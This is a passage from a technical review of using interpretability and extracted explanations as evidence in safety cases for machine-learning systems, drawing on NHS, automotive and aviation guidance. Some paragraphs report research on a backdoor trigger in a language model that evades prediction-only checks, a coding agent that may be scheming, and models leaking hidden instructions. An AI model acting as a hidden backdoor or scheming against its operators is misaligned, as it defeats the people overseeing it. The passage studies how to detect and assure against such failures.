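They justify their choice of each method with reasons rather than measurements, for example that DeepLIFT copes well with abrupt changes in a network's gradients. They do not report changing the highly ranked inputs across many patients to see whether the predictions respond as the ranking suggests. They note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods. They conclude that explanations are a valuable part of a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves, and that a system like theirs would often need clinical trials before hospitals could use it.

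*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument pattern for safety-critical systems. An argument pattern is a partial argument that developers complete with the claims and evidence for their own system. Developers can use the pattern to see which claims need support, but they still have to show for each new system that the explanation matches the network.

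Ward's York guidance adds that the right explanation depends on who needs it and when. Developers generally need to understand the whole model, while users need explanations of single decisions. Ward's *Interpretability techniques* also distinguishes understanding a past harmful decision from preventing future ones. An investigator who has the input from an accident can alter it piece by piece and rerun the network, but a developer trying to prevent accidents needs an explanation that holds for inputs nobody has seen.

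### Explanations in NHS safety documents

Suppliers of health software to Britain's National Health Service (NHS) must already write a safety case and keep a hazard log, which records hazards and the measures taken against them. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes adding explanations to these documents at five stages, from identifying hazards to monitoring the system after release.

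Gigiu illustrates the proposal with a simulated system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP scores combined over many predictions showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to breathing rate and blood lactate. The model might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms, and this risk was added to the hazard log. After retraining on additional data, the SHAP scores were better balanced. LIME explanations of single predictions also matched the expected medical reasoning. Both results became evidence in the safety case.

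SHAP is much better suited to the hazard log than to the safety case. If the scores are misleading, a mistaken entry in the log takes some time to investigate. In the safety case, the improved scores are meant to show that retraining dealt with the hazard. But the hazard was that the model would miss patients, and Gigiu gives no figure for how many it missed before or after retraining. A developer could also keep retraining until the scores look right, even if the predictions don't improve. Testing both versions of the model on patients with unusual symptoms would have been a more direct check.

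Gigiu describes such evidence as "corroborative rather than conclusive", to be used alongside tests of performance, bias and safety, but also calls it "core safety evidence rather than supplementary material". The sepsis example supports only the first description.

After release, Gigiu would track whether the importance scores change over time. This is practical because it doesn't require knowing each patient's true condition, which may take time to establish. A change is a reason to investigate, but it isn't always dangerous, because retraining can reverse the ranking of closely correlated inputs. Stable scores don't prove safety either, since a model can keep relying on the same inputs after their relationship to the illness has changed.

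Gigiu lists attention patterns among the suitable evidence for language models. This is questionable because Chlenski and colleagues found almost no connection between attention and the sentences that drove the models' answers.

### Interpretability evidence for frontier AI

Safety cases for the most capable AI models rely far more on testing than on interpretability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviews 112 studies and sorts their evidence into seven families. It lists six studies that explicitly use mechanistic evidence and infers its use in four more. About 40 explicitly use empirical evidence such as tests.

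The mechanistic family covers evidence as different as saliency maps of important inputs, features traced through a model, and formal proofs about parts of a system. A proof can rule out every exception to a rule, whereas some saliency maps barely change when a network's weights are randomised. An assessor therefore learns little from the label "mechanistic" alone.

The review also lists qualities evidence should have, including independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. An explanation could have all five and still be wrong. An independent team could extract the simple braking tree again from recent, representative readings that cover the whole range, and the tree would still differ from the network. For formal proofs, the review also requires the verified model to correspond to the system in use. It doesn't include this check for extracted rules and explanations,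 which need it too.

Interpretability is more convincing in the review's account of fixing known failures. Developers observe a failure, compare possible causes through experiments such as disabling parts of the system, fix the most likely cause and test again. In one example, they find out how a model comes to reveal its hidden instructions, add a filter to stop it and re-evaluate the system. If their explanation is wrong, the new tests may expose the mistake. The sepsis example lacked such a test, because the evidence that the fix worked was another set of explanations.

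The assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested, according to Barez and colleagues. They ask whether developers could detect deception or dangerous capabilities just as well without interpretability. If so, mechanistic evidence would add little to a safety case that already has good tests. They recommend treating interpretability as one of several layers of defence, not as a guarantee.

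### Assessing a decision-maker's understanding

A safety case can also contain good explanations that the person approving the system doesn't understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that this is becoming more likely as companies work faster and use AI to write their documents. They propose that decision-makers state in writing that they understand enough to make the decision, and support that claim with evidence.

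The evidence comes from tests of whether decision-makers can reason about the safety case, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. For each part of the case, they state whether they understand it themselves or have good grounds to rely on someone else. They also list what they don't understand and state whether the decision depends on it.

The method also requires an argument for each simplification in the safety case. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a model or idealisation that isn't literally true but is "true enough" to help people understand something. A surrogate fits this description, and whether it is true enough depends on the decision. The simple braking tree is true enough to support the claim that the vehicle brakes whenever either reading is above 2, but not the claim that the vehicle never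 brakes otherwise. Making this argument requires finding out where the surrogate and the network differ.

A decision-maker who understands the safety case may not understand the network. They could explain the braking tree perfectly and still be wrong about what the vehicle will do. The proposed tests check whether decision-makers can predict how a change, such as weaker evidence or a new use, would affect the safety case. An assessor could also ask them to predict the system's outputs on new inputs, then compare those predictions with the actual outputs.

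Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company's decision about whether to use an AI coding agent that might be scheming, or secretly working against its operators. They also tried it on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that the method could be applied to both and that it led them to revise the safety argument and the system's design. They devised tests of understanding but have not yet tried them, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions.

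Barrett and colleagues also report that frontier developers do not currently provide safety cases for their models. This is a practical obstacle for companies that build products on those models, because they could use such a safety case as part of their own. A company that can use the model only through the developer's service also lacks the access to weights and internal units that it would need to produce mechanistic evidence itself.

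## Criteria for admitting an extracted explanation as evidence

Standards and guidance for safety-critical AI mention explanations, but mostly leave developers to choose a method and show that its results are correct. Two proposals from 2026 are more specific. One rejects methods that produce the wrong type of output for the claim, and the other checks a model's explanations separately from its predictions. A developer could satisfy both and still submit a false rule, so a safety case needs further criteria.

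### What standards and guidance ask for

York's AMLAS process (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) takes developers through six stages, from setting safety requirements to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and counts 34 items of safety evidence that the process produces. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. An explanation therefore matters only as far as it helps show that the model performs well or is robust.

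*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers who test in a simulator to show that it represents the real operating environment, because simulators often reproduce effects such as sensor noise badly. A surrogate replaces the network in an argument much as a simulator replaces the real environment in a test, so it is reasonable to require developers to show that the surrogate represents the network. AMLAS also requires them to log the errors they expect from the model, so that the rest of the system can cope with them. A fault revealed by extracted rules could go into this log once someone has reproduced it on the network.

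Besides ISO 26262, the car industry has ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle the situation, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property. ISO/PAS 8800 also describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition activates a weakness in the AI, producing an error that can spread through the system. Developers have to identify these errors and weaknesses in their safety analysis.

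In aviation, the main guidance is the second issue of a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in March 2024. EASA wants applicants to identify who needs an explanation, what they need it for and which methods will provide it. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias, and help to show that there is no unintended behaviour. The last goal is very ambitious for EASA's example methods, which include saliency maps and local approximations, though EASA describes the examples as illustrative and expects them to change. EASA also considers explainability impractical until there is confidence in the system's performance, so explanations are meant to supplement a case that already has other support.

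The same paper has two objectives for "surrogate models", a term it usually uses for trained models that replace slower physics simulations. Applicants should record the accuracy and fidelity of the simulation, and should identify and reduce any uncertainty that the surrogate adds. EASA calls such a model "another step away from reality", and a rule set extracted from the network would be one step further. Both objectives would also suit extracted rules.

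EASA also expects evidence about the whole operational design domain, meaning all the conditions a system is designed for. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that applicants must show the domain has no safety gaps, for instance by dividing it into small boxes and examining each one. Dividing the braking network's inputs into nine unit squares would expose the simple tree's errors in the middle square. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives.

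These requirements may soon change. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds symbolic AI and so could matter to developers who deploy rules instead of a network. A separate aviation standard, ED-324, had a target date of December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). For now, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) gives the general principle that an explanation should be fit for its safety and operational context, but an assessor still needs a way to decide whether a particular explanation meets it.

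### Scoring methods by type of output

Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA derived 19 criteria for explanations of self-driving systems from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262. They cover seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. For each criterion, an explanation method scores 2 if its type of output satisfies the criterion, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it can't. The quality of the output doesn't affect the score.

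One criterion for identifying hazards is that the output contains a directed causal path from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour. SHAP scores 0 because it returns a ranked list of features, which would not contain a causal path even if the feature scores improved. A counterfactual example scores 1 because it shows a single path. A structural causal model scores 2 by definition, because it is a diagram of arrows from causes to effects with an equation for each effect.

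The table gives the totals for all six methods. GradCAM produces saliency maps, and a chain-of-causation trace is text that a driving model generates to describe and explain its actions.

| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual examples | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
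| GradCAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Priyadershi and colleagues then compare the best causal method (one of the first two rows) with the best of the other four at each stage. If the stage has $n$ criteria, the maximum score is $2n$ and the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best other score}}{2n}.$$

The structural causal model scores 8 out of 8 on the four criteria for hazard identification. Counterfactual examples, the best of the other methods, score 3, so the gap is $(8-3)/8 = 62.5\%$. The gap is 50% for incident investigation and for data management, and zero or negative for the other four stages. A stage counts as needing a causal method if the gap is at least 30%. Priyadershi and colleagues describe this threshold as a lead of at least two full passes over failures on a stage with four criteria, but a lead of three points, or one and a half passes, would be enough. None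 of their verdicts depends on the difference.

Extracted rules are not among the six methods, and it isn't obvious how they would score. The rule "if the sedation score is below −2, keep the patient on the ventilator" shows only that the outcome accompanies the condition. It could match every record even if the network used the ventilator mode and ignored sedation. One scorer might give the rule 2 because it leads from a condition to an outcome, like a directed path, while another might give it 0 because it has no causal content.

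### Cause and effect in the standards

The scores depend on how one reads the word "cause". Priyadershi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)].$$

The first is the average of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to be $x$. The second is the average of $Y$ if someone sets $X$ to $x$. They assume that a standard asking for causal evidence means the second, but acknowledge that this is an interpretation and that other readings would favour particular methods less. An engineer, for example, might take "cause" to mean a well-reasoned account of how something went wrong.

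Their reading is sensible for the claims themselves. Engineers look for the cause of a hazard so that they can remove it or guard against it, and whether that will work is a question about an intervention. If a vehicle makes more mistakes in the rain only because rainy roads are darker, better filtering of raindrops won't help.

The clauses that Priyadershi and colleagues cite describe how errors arise and what a safety analysis must identify. They don't imply that one explanation method must produce the whole causal chain, and engineers can assemble the analysis from several sources. For example, engineers could use SHAP to find a suspicious input, then change that input, rerun the network and add the result to the chain. The analysis would then include interventional evidence, even though SHAP itself fails the criterion.

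Priyadershi and colleagues' own experiment supports this objection. It used 1,996 driving clips, both clean and with seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, brightness and motion blur, at several severities. At the strictest statistical threshold, the fitted causal model contained a path to the vehicle's trajectory for only three of the seven disturbances. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven. The researchers class this comparison as correlational, but it is an intervention because the disturbances were deliberate changes to the input. The most complete causal evidence therefore came from changing the input and measuring the effect, without a causal diagram.

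The test of SHAP was also indirect, because the SHAP scores came from a separate model that predicted the size of the trajectory error and explained only about 12% of the variation. In one case, a change in brightness was followed by a trajectory error of 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes. The low rank may have resulted from a poor surrogate for the driving system as well as from SHAP's type of output.

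The rubric's most serious limitation, which Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge, is that it gives full marks to a causal diagram that contains a directed path, even if its arrows are wrong. In their fitted diagram, a looser threshold recovered the path for fog, but motion blur, rain and blocked sensors never appeared, although all three had measurable effects. An engineer who relied on the diagram would conclude that these conditions were harmless. When a program used signals further along the chain to predict the original disturbance, it was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common answer.

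Assessors can still use the rubric as a first filter, because it is quick to apply and can exclude a method before anyone spends time on its accuracy. So far, the scores reflect only the judgement of the people who proposed the rubric. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring and have promised to downgrade any verdict the raters contest.

### Checking explanations separately from predictions

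A model's predictions can pass every test while its reasons change. To address this, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* defines a "competence envelope", the set of operating conditions where both the predictions and the explanations meet a standard. These conditions include how far the data have shifted since training and how much training data there was. The standard sets minimums for $C$, the rate at which the model's conformal prediction sets contain the right answer, and $F$, a score for the explanation.

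In one experiment, a simple classifier predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages people would forward most. When the classifier was trained on January data and tested on later months, $C$ fell from 0.93 to 0.82 by May, while the feature importances stayed fairly stable. When the training set was cut from 4,000 messages to 300, the distance between the feature importances and their reference values rose from 0.13 to 0.33, but $C$ was still 0.91. A developer who checked only $C$ or only the feature importances would have missed one of these failures.

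The paper's main theorem concerns the sound and compromised models mentioned earlier, which get identical test results and differ only in how they use an input that is always zero in testing. Suppose the braking network had such a third input, and a compromised version did not brake whenever it was 1. The two versions would behave differently only if that input became 1 in service. A planted backdoor works the same way. In a related experiment on a language model with 1.5 billion weights, a hidden trigger phrase eventually worked 99% of the time, while $C$ on clean text stayed between 0.88 and 0.90.

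The score $F$ in the theorem compares the model's sensitivity to each input with the sensitivities of a trusted reference. It does not measure fidelity in the sense of agreement between a surrogate and a network. In the braking example, a low $F$ would mean that the model had changed, but only an accurate explanation would reveal this. The certificate therefore depends on a sound reference. If the developer recorded the reference from a network that already had the backdoor, the network would pass.

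The paper also concludes that detecting this kind of compromise requires access to the model's internal structure, but its proof covers only monitors that see nothing beyond results from the test distribution. A tester who can choose the inputs could set the third braking input to 1 and see the change immediately, or estimate the sensitivities by changing one input at a time. A rule-extraction method that only relabels recorded data can't find the trigger, but one that generates its own inputs, as TREPAN does, might find it without access to the model's weights.

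### From a measurement to a useful claim

Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020, requires developers to justify the step from evidence to claim. They first state what they measured, for example "the tree and the network agreed on 94.4% of evenly spread readings". Then they state the claim that is useful to the safety argument, such as "the network does not brake if both readings are at most 2". Writing out the step between them makes it plain that 94.4% agreement doesn't justify a claim about every input in a region.

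Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss ways to measure how strongly evidence $E$ supports a claim $C$. One of them is

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)},$$

which is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Expert approval of an extracted rule set scores close to zero as support for the claim that the network follows the rules, because experts would probably approve sensible rules either way.

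Test results are stronger evidence when there are more tests. Suppose the claim is that the network never breaks a rule, and the alternative is that it breaks the rule on one input in 1,000. A run of 100 random tests without a violation is only 1.1 times as likely under the claim as under the alternative, while a run of 10,000 is about 22,000 times as likely. But if the alternative is one violation in 10 million inputs, even 10,000 tests without a violation hardly favour the claim.

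The method also makes defeaters part of the safety case. A defeater is a specific reason why the evidence might fail to support its claim, such as "the tree may differ from the network when both readings are moderately high". If an investigation confirms the doubt, as it does here at readings of 1.8 and 1.8, the developer has to change the argument. If it refutes the doubt, the developer records the evidence against it, so that later reviewers can see which doubts have been considered. Doubts that nobody can resolve also stay in the record, with an argument that the risk they pose is acceptable.

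### Eight criteria for admission

The following criteria combine this guidance with lessons from the failures described in earlier sections, and do not come from any single standard. An explanation has to meet every criterion that applies to the claim it supports.

| Criterion | Example of a pass | Example of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| The output is the right type for the claim | A rule about braking supports a claim about when the network brakes | A ranking of important inputs supports a claim that the network never clears heavily sedated patients |
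| The scope is stated | The rule covers readings from 0 to 3 with both sensors working | A report gives a fidelity of 99% without the distribution of inputs |
| There is a proof, or a limit on disagreement where the hazard lies | The surrogate and network agree on 3,000 independent cases of heavily sedated patients | They agree on 99.5% of all patients |
| The test data are independent of the extraction | The developer fixes the rules, then collects a new sample | The developer corrects the rules and reports agreement on the same sample |
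| Causal claims survive intervention | Changing only the ventilator mode changes the output as predicted | The explanation matches past records, in which mode and sedation always change together |
| Repeated extraction gives the same result | The same condition appears in 20 extractions from different samples | Half of the extractions name sedation and half name the ventilator mode |
| The explanation belongs to one version of the network | A digital fingerprint of the examined file matches the installed file | The network keeps learning after the extraction |
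| Defeaters are on record | The safety case lists each doubt, who investigated it and what they found | The developer tries five extraction methods and reports only the most favourable |

The first two criteria prevent a developer from using an explanation as evidence for a claim it cannot support. Scope includes whether the explanation describes the whole network or a single output, which EASA also wants applicants to state explicitly. Scope also includes showing that the rule's condition can occur. If heavily sedated patients are too rare for anyone to collect 3,000 independent cases, the developer should report the weaker limit that the available cases support, or look for a proof.

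Averaging disagreement over mostly harmless inputs can overstate a surrogate's fidelity, and so can reusing the data that shaped it. Measuring disagreement on hazardous inputs from independent data prevents both errors. The 3,000 cases in the table support, with 95% confidence, a disagreement rate of no more than about 1 in 1,000 among heavily sedated patients. This would be admissible evidence for a claim of that strength, but almost no evidence for a claim of 1 in 10 million. A proof on the network itself makes these measurements unnecessary.

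The intervention criterion applies only to claims about causes or the effects of changes. If a developer has proved that the network always keeps heavily sedated patients on the ventilator, the claim holds whether the network uses sedation itself or something that reliably indicates sedation within the proof's scope. A hospital that plans to change its ventilator settings needs to know which one the network uses, unless the proof also covers the new settings.

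An extracted rule should be stable, meaning that it reappears when extraction is repeated on other samples, because a rule found once can reflect an accident of the sample. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, lists instability as a drawback of decision trees, the usual product of rule extraction. A developer who extracts a tree once can't tell which of its tests would appear again. A stable rule can still be wrong, because if every sample has the same gap, every extraction can repeat the same mistake. A rule that has been proved doesn't have to be stable, since it is true of the network even if only one extraction in 20 found it.

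An explanation is also no longer admissible once the network changes, even in ways that developers may consider minor, such as storing the weights with fewer digits. Matching fingerprints show that two files are identical, but two computers can still produce different outputs from them, so the developer also has to check the hardware. AMLAS includes a similar check because developers make assumptions about the target hardware while building the model.

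Finally, an extracted explanation should come with a record of defeaters, including failed extractions. Without one, an assessor sees only the evidence that survived and can't judge how hard anyone tried to refute it. For example, if a developer extracts 20 rule sets and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a single pass is unremarkable because luck alone would produce one on average.

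### A safety argument for the braking network

Suppose the vehicle must brake whenever either sensor gives a high hazard reading. The developer's simple tree has two rules, "brake if either reading is above 2" and "otherwise do not brake". A solver has proved that the first rule holds for the network and that the second does not.

The rule is true of the trained network but can be slightly wrong for the version installed in the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle's computer rounds every number to one decimal place. If one reading is 2.04 and the other is 0, the computer rounds the first to 2.0, the hidden units output 1.0 and 0, and their sum is exactly 1. The network brakes only if the sum is above 1, so the vehicle doesn't brake, although the trained network would.

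The developer can deal with this by leaving a margin in the top claim:

1. The vehicle's network commands braking whenever either reading is above 2.1, for readings from 0 to 3. This claim rests on the next three.
2. The trained network brakes whenever either reading is above 2. The evidence is a solver's proof for each sensor, which a second, independently written solver has confirmed.
3. The installed network gives the same output as the trained network would give for the rounded readings. The evidence is a matching fingerprint for the file, together with an analysis of the computer's arithmetic. The network only subtracts 1 from each reading, replaces negative results with 0 and adds, so numbers with one decimal place need no further rounding.
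4. Any reading above 2.1 is still above 2 after rounding. This follows from the rounding rule, since such a reading becomes 2.1 or more.

The proved rule is admissible as evidence for the second claim. It is the right type of output, it has a stated scope, and its condition can occur. The proof covers every input, so the developer doesn't need independent test data or repeated extractions, and there is no causal claim to test by intervention. The recorded defeaters should include a solver error, which the second solver makes less likely, rounding, which the margin accounts for, and the possibility that a faulty sensor might read 0 in front of an obstacle. The proof doesn't cover sensor faults, so a different part of the safety case has to.

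The developer has to reject the tree's other rule, that the vehicle does not brake if both readings are at most 2, because the network brakes at 1.8 and 1.8. The 94.4% agreement rate doesn't change this. If the safety case needs a claim about unnecessary braking, the developer can use the weaker rule that the solver proved, with a cut-off of 1.5 for both readings. This rule needs no extra margin because two readings of at most 1.5 are still at most 1.5 after rounding, so the sum can't exceed 1.

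The developer could also replace "never" with "on at most 1 in 18 inputs", the limit that the transfer bound gives for evenly spread readings. That claim would be admissible only with evidence that readings in service are evenly spread.

The tree is still useful outside the safety argument. It suggested the rule that the solver later proved. Testers can focus on the middle square, where the tree and the network differ, and ask whether braking is appropriate there. Engineers could also use the tree to explain the network to new colleagues, if they label it as approximate and show the triangle where it is wrong.

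### Evidence that falls short

One can object that these criteria are too strict. Safety cases have always included imperfect evidence, such as tests that cover only some situations, and several weak pieces of evidence can sometimes add up to a strong case. Under these criteria, hardly any current explanation of a large language model would be admissible for a broad safety claim. If developers get no credit for partial explanations, they may stop producing them, and assessors would then know less about the system.

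The driving experiment gives this objection some support. For errors that the model's written reasons did not reflect, SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five features 52.9% of the time, even though it is inadmissible as causal evidence under the rubric. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that an inadmissible method can outperform a badly fitted admissible one in practice. They would let engineers use such a method to find possible triggers and decide what to investigate first, but not as the primary causal evidence.

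An extracted rule that fails the criteria can still guide testing without supporting a claim itself, because the tests run on the network and their results don't depend on the rule. A developer can also narrow the claim until the evidence is good enough for it. For example, an explanation may be admissible as evidence that two features influenced a particular answer, but not that the model refuses all harmful requests. Because the criteria depend on the claim, they exclude less than they seem to.

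Weak pieces of evidence can legitimately be combined only if they can fail independently. Three explanations that rely on the same recorded data may have the same gaps, and their agreement would then be weak evidence about new situations. The developer would have to show that at least one explanation would probably have given a different result if the claim were false.

Testers who use a surrogate to choose their tests will look in the wrong places if it misidentifies the dangers, so some tests should be random or chosen by people who haven't seen the surrogate. Suppose an attribution graph suggests that a language model refuses malware requests because of one particular feature. Testers can write requests that do not activate the feature and see whether the model still refuses. Those results can go into the safety case even if the graph turns out to be wrong.
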